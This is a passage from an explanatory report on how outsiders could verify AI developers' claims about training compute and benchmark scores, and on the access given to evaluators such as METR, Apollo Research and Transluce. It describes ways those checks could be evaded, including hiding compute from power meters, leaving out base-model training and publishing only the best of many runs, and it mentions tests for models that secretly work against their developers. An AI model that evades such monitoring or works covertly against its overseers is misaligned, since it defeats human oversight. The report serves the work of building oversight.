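| Motive to misreport | Usually none until something goes wrong, then fear of blame | Lighter legal duties, better sales or an earlier release |
| Repeatability | Physicists can measure the beam again at any time | Outsiders can retest a released model but cannot observe a past training run |
| Cost of a check | A short measurement or a set of posted detectors | Modest for many benchmarks, about $17 million to repeat a run of 10^25 FLOP |
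| Secrecy | Patient records are confidential, but the machine's output is not a trade secret | Data, model design and use of chips are often trade secrets |
| Physical reference standard | A calibration laboratory's standard for dose | None for the operations in a past run |
| Professional duty | A qualified physicist answers for the calibration | No licensed profession answers for the figures |

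The physicist in Columbus and an AI developer differ less in motive than they appear to. The physicist had nothing to gain from overdosing patients, and had a motive to falsify records only after the mistake came out. A developer could end up in the same position if it reported its compute honestly and then discovered that the figure was too low.

Professional duty is more formal in hospitals, partly because of rules that came after the Columbus accident. In January 1979, the NRC began to require a qualified expert to calibrate teletherapy units every year. Hospitals must also do spot-checks between calibrations. Under the rules FindLaw reproduces, someone else may take the spot-check measurements, but the authorised medical physicist must review them within 15 days and report the results in writing. The NRC's *§ 35.632 Full calibration measurements on teletherapy units* requires a new full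 calibration if a spot-check is off by more than 5%.

Such duties did not stop one physicist from inventing ten documents. They work mainly because the next physicist can measure the beam and expose a colleague who lied. An AI developer could appoint a qualified person to sign its compute report, but that person's successor could check it only against the same logs.

### Training that nobody declared

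Even authentic logs can be incomplete. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026 and presented it as evidence of its own research. VentureBeat reported that the announcement did not mention that the model was built from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, a software developer who goes by Fynn used a program to display Cursor's traffic and found the model's identifier in it.

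Cursor then confirmed the connection. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, estimated that Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the share as a quarter of the pre-training, which is not quite the same quantity.

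Cursor left this out of a product announcement, and there is no sign that it gave a regulator a false figure. But if eWeek's version is right, a total that covered only Cursor's own training would be 25% too low. A recalculation would not reveal the gap, because every number in the total could be correct, and an outside estimate with a 30% margin of error probably would not reveal it either. Fynn found the base model only because Cursor had left the model's name in traffic that passed through customers' computers, and training an internal model would leave no such clue.

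To show that nothing is missing from its records, a developer has to account for all its chips, including those used for other work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which the developer verifiably declares every job and shows that the jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a weaker requirement, proof that a large enough share of the chip-hours went to other work.

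For a big company, that share has to be very high. A data centre with 20,000 H100s provides 175 million chip-hours a year, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million of them. To rule out one such run in a year, the operator would have to account for at least 96% of the chip-hours. It would also have to prove what each job was, since final training runs are a minority of research spending and a developer could label an undeclared run as experiments.

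Compute accounting would not have revealed Cursor's omission. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 separately, so Cursor's own chip-hours could have added up without including that training. The checker also has to ask where the starting weights came from.

The accounts would also balance if a developer trained on chips the checker did not know about. Parshall examines whether data from the US electricity grid could reveal secret sites. Even a group of 16 H100s, the smallest case in the study, draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 households. It also runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1% had such a steady load.

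Utilities already find sites of this size. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared the electricity entering its local lines with the amounts on customers' meters to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 such sites existed at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

The chips are much harder to find when they share a large business's electricity meter, because they add little to the total use, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. The table gives Parshall's estimates of how many visits a year they would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The estimates are based on the assumption that the evader's training method is limited only by computing speed.

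| Size of the secret run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year, if a host uses at least five times the site's power | Visits a year, if small sites can hide in much larger hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A larger run is easier to find because it needs more sites, and each site adds people who might reveal it, such as electricians and the host's staff. A run at the EU's threshold would be the hardest to find.

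These estimates assume that inspectors recognise the chips whenever they visit the right site, and that the grid data are trustworthy. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. The study also assumes that a separate inspection regime covers a company's declared data centres. A leading AI developer would have little need for 13 secret sites if it could use 4% of a declared data centre and misreport the work.

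### The best of several tries

A developer that tests a model repeatedly and publishes only the best score reports a true number but omits the others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site turns the votes into model scores. It let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the result they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

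The best of several scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually one that chance pushed up. Scores in the study had 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±20 points, which means a standard error of about 10. If 27 identical versions had normally distributed errors of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

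To test the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of the second gap may be a real difference in quality, and choosing the better version to release is normal development. The score misleads readers who don't know how many versions the company tried.

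The size of the advantage is uncertain. In the paper's simulation, 10 versions add about 100 points according to the summary, but 20 versions add about 50 according to the main text. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Neither problem affects the basic statistical point.

Meta's published score had another fault. The company had customised the unreleased version behind it to please human voters. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes the site's operators as saying Meta should have made this clearer. The operators then tested the version Meta had released, and it ranked behind older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

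That retest corrected the score but could not have shown how many private versions there had been. Singh and colleagues could count them only because the tests took place on a public website, where the researchers collected thousands of comparisons. When a developer runs a benchmark on its own machines, outsiders have nothing similar to collect. Because auditors in a level 2 audit see some of the testing logs and repeat some of the tests, Brundage and colleagues think the auditors could detect such selection, but only in the areas they sample.

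A checker who reruns the benchmark is unlikely to detect that the developer chose which run to publish. In the earlier example of a 198-question benchmark, a model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best of five runs would be 1.9 points too high on average. A checker who averaged 16 runs and believed that the developer had made only one would tolerate a gap of 3.2 points, so the inflated score would usually pass. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer could instead publish the lowest of the five scores, which would usually pass too.

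## Checking without relying on the developer's records

An auditor who doubted the Columbus physicist's documents could have measured the cobalt source with their own detector. Researchers have proposed several ways to give someone checking an AI developer similar evidence, which the developer either did not write or can no longer change. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the checker has to confirm both that the computing a developer declares took place as described and that the developer did no other large-scale computing.

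*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) stated that regulators still relied on developers' own reports of training compute because there was no technical way to check them. Methods for checking them are at an early stage, though some of their components are in commercial use for other purposes.

| Method | What the outside checker holds | What a successful check shows | State in late 2026 |
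|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments and recomputed segments | Fingerprints of saved stages of training | The sampled parts of the run happened as declared | Tested on small models and on fine-tuning |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A fingerprint of the model and a mathematical proof | A stated calculation on secret data is correct | Works for single evaluations and fine-tuning steps; only a design for large training runs |
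| Physical measurement | Readings from the checker's own meters or network taps | A limit on how much computing took place | Tested on a few chips |
| Attested test runs | A report signed by protected hardware | A particular model and test program produced the score | Prototype |
| Data-centre accounting | A list of chips and jobs, checked by the other methods | Too little capacity was left for a large undeclared run | On paper |

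### Fingerprints of a training run

During a long run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the model's parameters. A hash function can turn this file into a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. The developer commits to each checkpoint by sending its fingerprint to the checker, or posting it in a public register, as soon as it saves the file. The developer keeps the checkpoint itself, and if the checker later asks for it, the checker can recalculate the fingerprint to see whether the file has changed. The developer can commit to its training data in the same way.

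A commitment makes later changes to a record detectable but does not show that the record is true. If hospitals had been required to file a fingerprint of every calibration report on the day they wrote it, the Columbus physicist could not have produced ten convincing reports after the investigation began. But a physicist who invented the readings that day could still have filed a fingerprint of the false report.

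The checker therefore also has to repeat some of the training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a procedure that divides a run into segments of 50 steps. The trainer commits to the checkpoints at both ends of each segment and to the order of the data. The checker then picks segments at random, ideally using a random number generated after the trainer has committed. For each one, the trainer hands over the starting checkpoint and the data, and the checker runs the 50 steps and compares the result with the committed end checkpoint.

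Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, and a false segment always fails when the checker recomputes it. Each random draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so k draws catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 29 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
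| 1% | 10% | 25% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

The formula does not include the length of the run, so sampling is attractive for very large runs. If a developer divided a run of 10^25 FLOP into 10,000 segments, recomputing 300 of them would cost about $500,000, compared with $17 million for the whole run.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, far smaller than any commercial language model. Some of their simulated trainers stopped early and made up the rest of the record. The formula predicts that when a tenth of a run's segments are fabricated, ten checks will miss the fabrication at most 35% of the time. In the experiments, the checks missed it in 31% to 49% of runs, depending on the type of model, and the highest figure was mostly due to bad luck in which segments were drawn for checking. When half the segments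 were fabricated, the checks caught every run.

The researchers also tried to detect fabricated runs without recomputing anything, using only statistics the trainer reported. Their statistical detectors scored a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Studying the records more closely is little help if a trainer copies its false records from genuine ones.

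The formula holds only if the trainer commits to the whole run before learning which segments the checker has drawn. It gives the chance of finding widespread fabrication, but one false segment may be enough to hide undeclared training. Suppose a developer trained a model for longer than it declared. If the declared checkpoints have to form an unbroken chain from the starting values to the released model, the extra training must appear somewhere as a jump in the parameters, perhaps within a single segment out of 10,000. Checking 300 segments at random would find that jump 3% of the time. The checker could improve the odds by also examining any segment in which the parameters change by an unusually large amount.

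Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not yet require an unbroken chain, although comparing the fingerprints of neighbouring segments would establish one. With such a chain, a checker could also detect a borrowed starting model like Cursor's by regenerating the random starting values from the recorded settings and seeing whether they match. The checker still could not tell how much compute the developer used to generate its training data, which the European Commission counts.

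*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes that an auditor repeat the entire run, which avoids the gaps that sampling leaves. The trainer and auditor each build a Merkle tree by combining the fingerprints of their checkpoints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the whole run. If the two final fingerprints differ, they compare the ones below, halving the disputed stretch each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the first mismatch, and a judge has to rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is wrong. The method suits a customer who suspects the company it hired to train a small model, but for a run of 10^25 FLOP, repeating the training would cost the auditor the full $17 million.

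### Why an honest rerun gives a different answer

Both procedures compare the checker's parameters with the developer's, and on ordinary chips two honest runs do not match exactly. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In a common 16-bit format, adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which is rounded to −65,504 because the format cannot store it, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

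Different chips add numbers in different orders, so the same calculation can give different results. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation with four products that comes to 0 on one type of Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. These differences accumulate over a training run. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three types of chip with the same software, data order and random seed. The three versions were between 89.9% and 90.7% accurate, but could make quite different predictions for the same picture.

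A physicist faces a similar problem when two dose programs use different algorithms, and one solution in both cases is an action level, a limit above which a difference is investigated. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs by rerunning segments of the checker's own training. For their image classifiers, the permitted error ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the parameters moved during the segment. Near the top of that range, a segment that the trainer had only partly computed passed the check. The checker also had to do a full training run to set the limits and build the statistical test, so the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once.

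*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit with less computing, by repeating a short early part of the run on different chips. It compares gradients, the corrections that training calculates at each step, because later operations can shrink a discrepancy before it reaches the parameters. With the training settings fixed, the limit rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. None of the attacks tested succeeded, including one by a trainer who knew the limit and stayed just inside it. In a test with the language model Qwen3, checking increased the computing required by 14.3%.

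Su and colleagues designed the system for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the settings in advance, and a committee repeats random parts of the work. Most of the committee must be honest, and in a dispute the company doing the training has to show the committee the underlying data. A leading developer, by contrast, sets its own task and regards most of that information as a trade secret.

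Researchers have also tried to remove the differences altogether. In Srivastava and colleagues' system, both parties calculate with extra digits and round after each operation. When a result lies near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice. The trainer and auditor then got identical parameters on different chips, both when training an image model with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual. The researchers left for future work the problem of training across many chips, which every large model requires.

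Newer methods imitate the original chip. Badash and colleagues worked out the order in which three generations of Nvidia chips add and round, and reproduced large matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, correct to the last digit. The checker only has to know which chip the developer used. Matrix multiplication is most, but not all, of the work in training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) achieved exact agreement for running a finished language model, though not for training one. Cankaya points out that exact agreement makes the accumulated rounding errors useful evidence, because they depend on the hardware and software used. A developer that misreported either would probably get the last digits wrong.

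### Proofs that keep the model secret

To recompute a segment, the checker has to see a checkpoint, which is the developer's most valuable secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer commits to the secret data by giving the checker a fingerprint of it, then runs a calculation on the data and produces a proof that the stated result is correct. The proof reveals nothing else. The checker needs only the fingerprint and the proof, which takes a fraction of a second to check. The checker has to trust the cryptography but not the developer or the chip maker.

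The difficulty is that the proof is slow to produce. A system called Kaizen can prove that one step of training followed the rules. For a small image model, this takes about 15 minutes a step according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues. At 15 minutes each, a million steps would take more than 28 years. Fine-tuning is faster to prove if the developer trains only a small set of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step for this kind of fine-tuning, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days.

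Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a full training run with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000, so a $17 million run would cost about $8.5 trillion to prove.

Liang and colleagues prove a property of the finished model rather than of its training. The developer commits to the model's weights before the checker chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the committed model does on those questions. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on a 512-token text took 131 seconds. At that speed, a 198-question benchmark would take about seven hours. But modern reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens per answer and may use tools that this kind of proof does not cover. The method could eventually confirm some benchmark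 scores of closed models, but it provides no information about training compute.

Sampling also reduces the computing needed for proofs. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives an example with 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. It uses an older proof system that needs 803 seconds for each request to a 13-billion-parameter model. If the operator set aside 100 of the chips to produce proofs, the checker could test about 11,000 requests a day. A day without failures would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, which could still be nearly five million requests.

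Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose applying the same idea to training. The developer would commit in advance to its data, starting weights and model design, and fingerprint many intermediate results during every training step. The checker would then ask for proofs of randomly chosen pieces of the computation. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. The estimate excludes the cost of the proofs.

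They have not built the system, and they expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, or reinforcement learning, so it would not work for many current models.

Their design includes a device on the data centre's network that the developer does not control. They note that without one, the developer would supply every commitment and could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. In the terms used for dose checks, fingerprints and proofs provide an independent method but not independent case inputs.

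### Meters, network taps and memory tests

A checker can get independent inputs by measuring the chips from outside, much as a phantom's detectors measure a beam. For example, it can measure the chips' electricity use with its own power meter and compare the result with the energy the declared work should have needed.

In a 2026 experiment on two older Nvidia V100 chips, an estimator worked out the compute of small training runs without seeing their code. Its median error was 10.4% on runs not used to calibrate it, and 12.9% when it had only power readings. Against deliberate evasion, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The Commission's guidelines allow an honest developer's figure to be off by 30%, so an estimator with a median error of 25% would still be useful.

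Those readings came from the chips' built-in sensors, which the developer would control in a real data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used separate hardware to record the current flowing into a newer chip, Nvidia's H200, while the chip trained models, ran finished ones and did work unrelated to AI.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much extra work a skilled operator could hide even from a perfect power meter. The energy needed for an operation varies, and the operator controls much of what affects it. On Nvidia's A100 chips, they found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity, and their calculation allows for as much as 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because they define capacity by the speed of the declared number format, and hidden work might use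 a faster one. An estimator that holds up against one experimenter's attempts may therefore fail against a better-prepared operator.

Cankaya's design, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, would use network taps to fingerprint all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips. The checker would receive only the fingerprints. The developer would store the traffic and have to produce any part of it on demand, inside a sealed room in its own data centre. There, at least three computers would repeat the work that supposedly produced the traffic. The developer, the checker and a third party would each supply one that they trust, and nothing would leave the room unless all three agreed. If the developer could not produce the data behind a fingerprint, it would fail the check.

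Companies already use taps for other purposes, and Cankaya mentions 60 devices that record traffic at the Frankfurt stock exchange. But the links between chips in a training run are much faster than those that carry answers to users, and engineers have yet to show that they can tap the faster links reliably at a reasonable cost. A failed comparison would also be hard to interpret, because it could result from cheating, a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how to investigate.

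Cankaya also describes a memory test. The checker fills a chip's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the chip answers fast enough, the data must be in its own memory, which leaves no room for anything else. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds and fetching data from another server takes one or two, so the difference is measurable in principle. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell local memory from another server's. The test also interrupts normal work, for tens of minutes when clearing a whole group of chips.

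The checker still has to trust that all these devices are in the right place and that no cable bypasses them, so people have to inspect and guard the site.

### Attested test runs

For benchmark scores, protected hardware can supply a record that the developer cannot edit. Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how such a processor proves what it is running through remote attestation. The checker sends the processor a random number. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and settings it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint and the number together with a secret key that the checker can trace to the manufacturer. Because the signature covers the random number, nobody can pass off an old report as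 new.

If the program also fingerprints the model's weights, the questions and the scaffold, the signed report ties the score to all three. If Llama 4's scores had been attested this way, anyone could have compared the fingerprint in the report with the released model's and discovered that Meta had switched versions. The method also keeps the checker's private questions hidden from the developer and a closed model's weights hidden from the checker.

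Attestation could also limit selective reporting. If each attested run needs a new random number from the checker, the checker can count the developer's runs. If the questions are private, the developer cannot practise on them elsewhere. Attestation shows which scaffold the developer used but not whether it brought out the model's full ability, so the checker would want to choose the scaffold for tests of dangerous skills.

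*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype that tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3 on ordinary processors, which made the test slow and expensive. The paper estimates that protected AI chips would cut the overhead to about five times the cost of a normal test. Nvidia already sells such chips, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

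The checker has to trust whoever makes or runs the protected hardware, which for the prototype was Amazon's cloud company. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one chip can sign false reports, which would void the guarantees. A commercial developer is less likely than a government to attempt that and would face a severe penalty if caught, so attestation may be good enough to check benchmark scores long before it is good enough to verify treaties.

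### Accounting for every chip

None of these checks is enough to find a training run that the developer never declared. For data centres the checker knows about, Baker and colleagues propose combining two of the methods. The checker recomputes random samples of the declared work to confirm that it took place, and uses meters to estimate how much work the chips did in total. If that total matches the amount declared, the chips can have done little undeclared work.

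Kimpson and colleagues calculated that the amount of work that could stay hidden falls from at least 41% of capacity to 5.9% if the checker can rerun the declared work under the conditions observed on site and the operator accepts further restrictions. That is still a lot for a large developer. At full speed, 20,000 H100s could perform about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the A100 result also held for H100s, 5.9% of that total would be 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for three training runs above the EU's higher threshold. The same margin would be much more useful for checking a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

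Another approach is to make large undeclared runs impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but the connection out of the group would be too slow for training. The chips could still answer users' requests, which need little outside traffic. This would take only minor changes to existing technology. However, it suits data centres whose operators have promised not to train large models, and leading developers have made no such promise.

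Cankaya doubts that checking totals is enough. A total shows little about what a model was trained to do or how the developer uses it, so the design is meant to record every job. The design is a working draft, and the part that would compare recorded jobs with the chips' capacity consists mostly of a reference to unfinished research. Cankaya expects the system to be politically acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the chips it monitors, and preferably less than 1%.

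Undeclared data centres are a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. The smaller ones cannot be identified from outside by their power use, since large hospitals, hotels and cold stores also draw power around the clock. The network traffic typical of training stays inside the building. The 16-chip sites in Parshall's study would be too small for either estimate.

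*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory and track them from there. Inspectors might also locate chips by timing their responses to signals from several known places, since a fast enough response shows that a chip is nearby, but this needs better protection against tampering than current chips have. Inspectors would have to start with owners' declarations of the chips they already have, then visit the data centres to count them.

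## Who does the checking: access, independence and the right to publish

Someone has to read the meters, choose the training segments to recompute and visit the data centres. Hospitals employ a second physicist to check doses, but AI developers have no equivalent post. In late 2026 the nearest candidates for this work are a few research groups that developers have invited to examine their systems and, in Europe, a regulator with legal powers.

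### What the job needs

The checker has to be competent. A medical physicist is trained for the work and knows roughly what a normal setting looks like, whereas the Edinburgh radiographers could operate RadCalc without understanding its warnings. A person who checks compute needs to know how chips behave in a long training run, and one who checks benchmark scores needs to know how a scaffold can affect them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess. She added that reviewers' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

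The checker also needs access to the inputs. A second physicist can open the plan, the treatment instructions and the scan, and can measure the beam. Someone checking a compute figure would need the raw logs and a meter that the developer does not control.

The physicist who checks a dose has little independence from the hospital's interests, because the hospital pays both the physicist and the planner. This is safe only where nobody gains from a wrong figure. An AI developer could gain from one, so a checker on its payroll would be a poor safeguard.

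The physicist has more power over a treatment than any outsider now has over an AI developer. Task Group 114 wants the check finished before the first session, so a physicist who refuses to sign can hold up the treatment. A checker of AI figures would need a similar power, such as being able to make a developer follow the stricter rules until a dispute is settled.

Radiotherapy offers less guidance on the right to publish. The second physicist reports the result to colleagues, who can correct the plan, and trial auditors keep a hospital's failures anonymous. Most people who rely on a developer's figures are outside the company, so they learn nothing from a check unless the checker can publish the result.

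### METR's access at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators are to see such material and publish their conclusions. The METR team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

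Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the announcement, gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

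The architecture category could matter for a compute check, because METR might be able to estimate compute from a model's architecture but not be able to show anyone the estimate.

### What METR could and could not conclude

METR's best-known review of the autumn came out five days after the announcement but did not use the new access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication.

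Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered.

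Even this limited access changed Jurkovic and colleagues' view on one point. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Anthropic also wrote the private report, and a reviewer who works only from a report cannot find an incident that its writers omitted.

The same limit applied to METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025. Anthropic supplied all the non-public evidence, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026), reviewing a later report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. The only evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's account was that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major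 incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without this evidence.

A longer METR assessment, published on 5 November, came closer to a second check. METR spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

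In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR recalculated one of Anthropic's indicators from figures in the private report and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the arithmetic, but it made the speed-up sound well below two when it was very close to two.

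METR also made its own estimate from a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. When results depend this much on the method, a checker who reported only the figure closest to the developer's would give a false impression of agreement.

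The public cannot repeat most of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. It could redact anything non-public from this assessment. That right was much broader than the one it had announced in October, probably because the work had begun in August. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

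In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. As with a compute threshold, a small difference in judgement could decide which precautions applied.

### OpenAI's four assessors

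In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the agreements the company announced on 16 November were for narrower access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the whole pilot as much more restrictive than the promise.

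The four organisations have different tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Closest it comes to a compute or benchmark figure |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Results of tests for such behaviour |
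| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitoring system | Samples of the model's work during that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Test transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Nothing stated |

Apollo Research has the largest published commitment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo had already argued in September for access throughout development. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier.

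Transluce's pilot runs for six weeks from early December. Its staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' written reasoning and many transcripts from past training and test runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information and for a delay before publication. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research may publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

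Transluce is under a stricter rule and may not publish any results on internal-only models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee could act on a bad finding about an internal-only model, but the public would not learn of the finding from Transluce's report.

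Neither company, in its published terms, asks anyone to confirm a model's training compute or a benchmark score from a launch announcement. METR has seen compute data at Anthropic, but it used the data to judge how fast the company's models were improving. Transluce's work is the closest to a benchmark check, because a transcript is the raw record used to calculate a score. With enough transcripts, its staff could recalculate the results of OpenAI's alignment tests. They would also need a full list of runs to know whether OpenAI had left any out.

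### A proposal for an auditing profession

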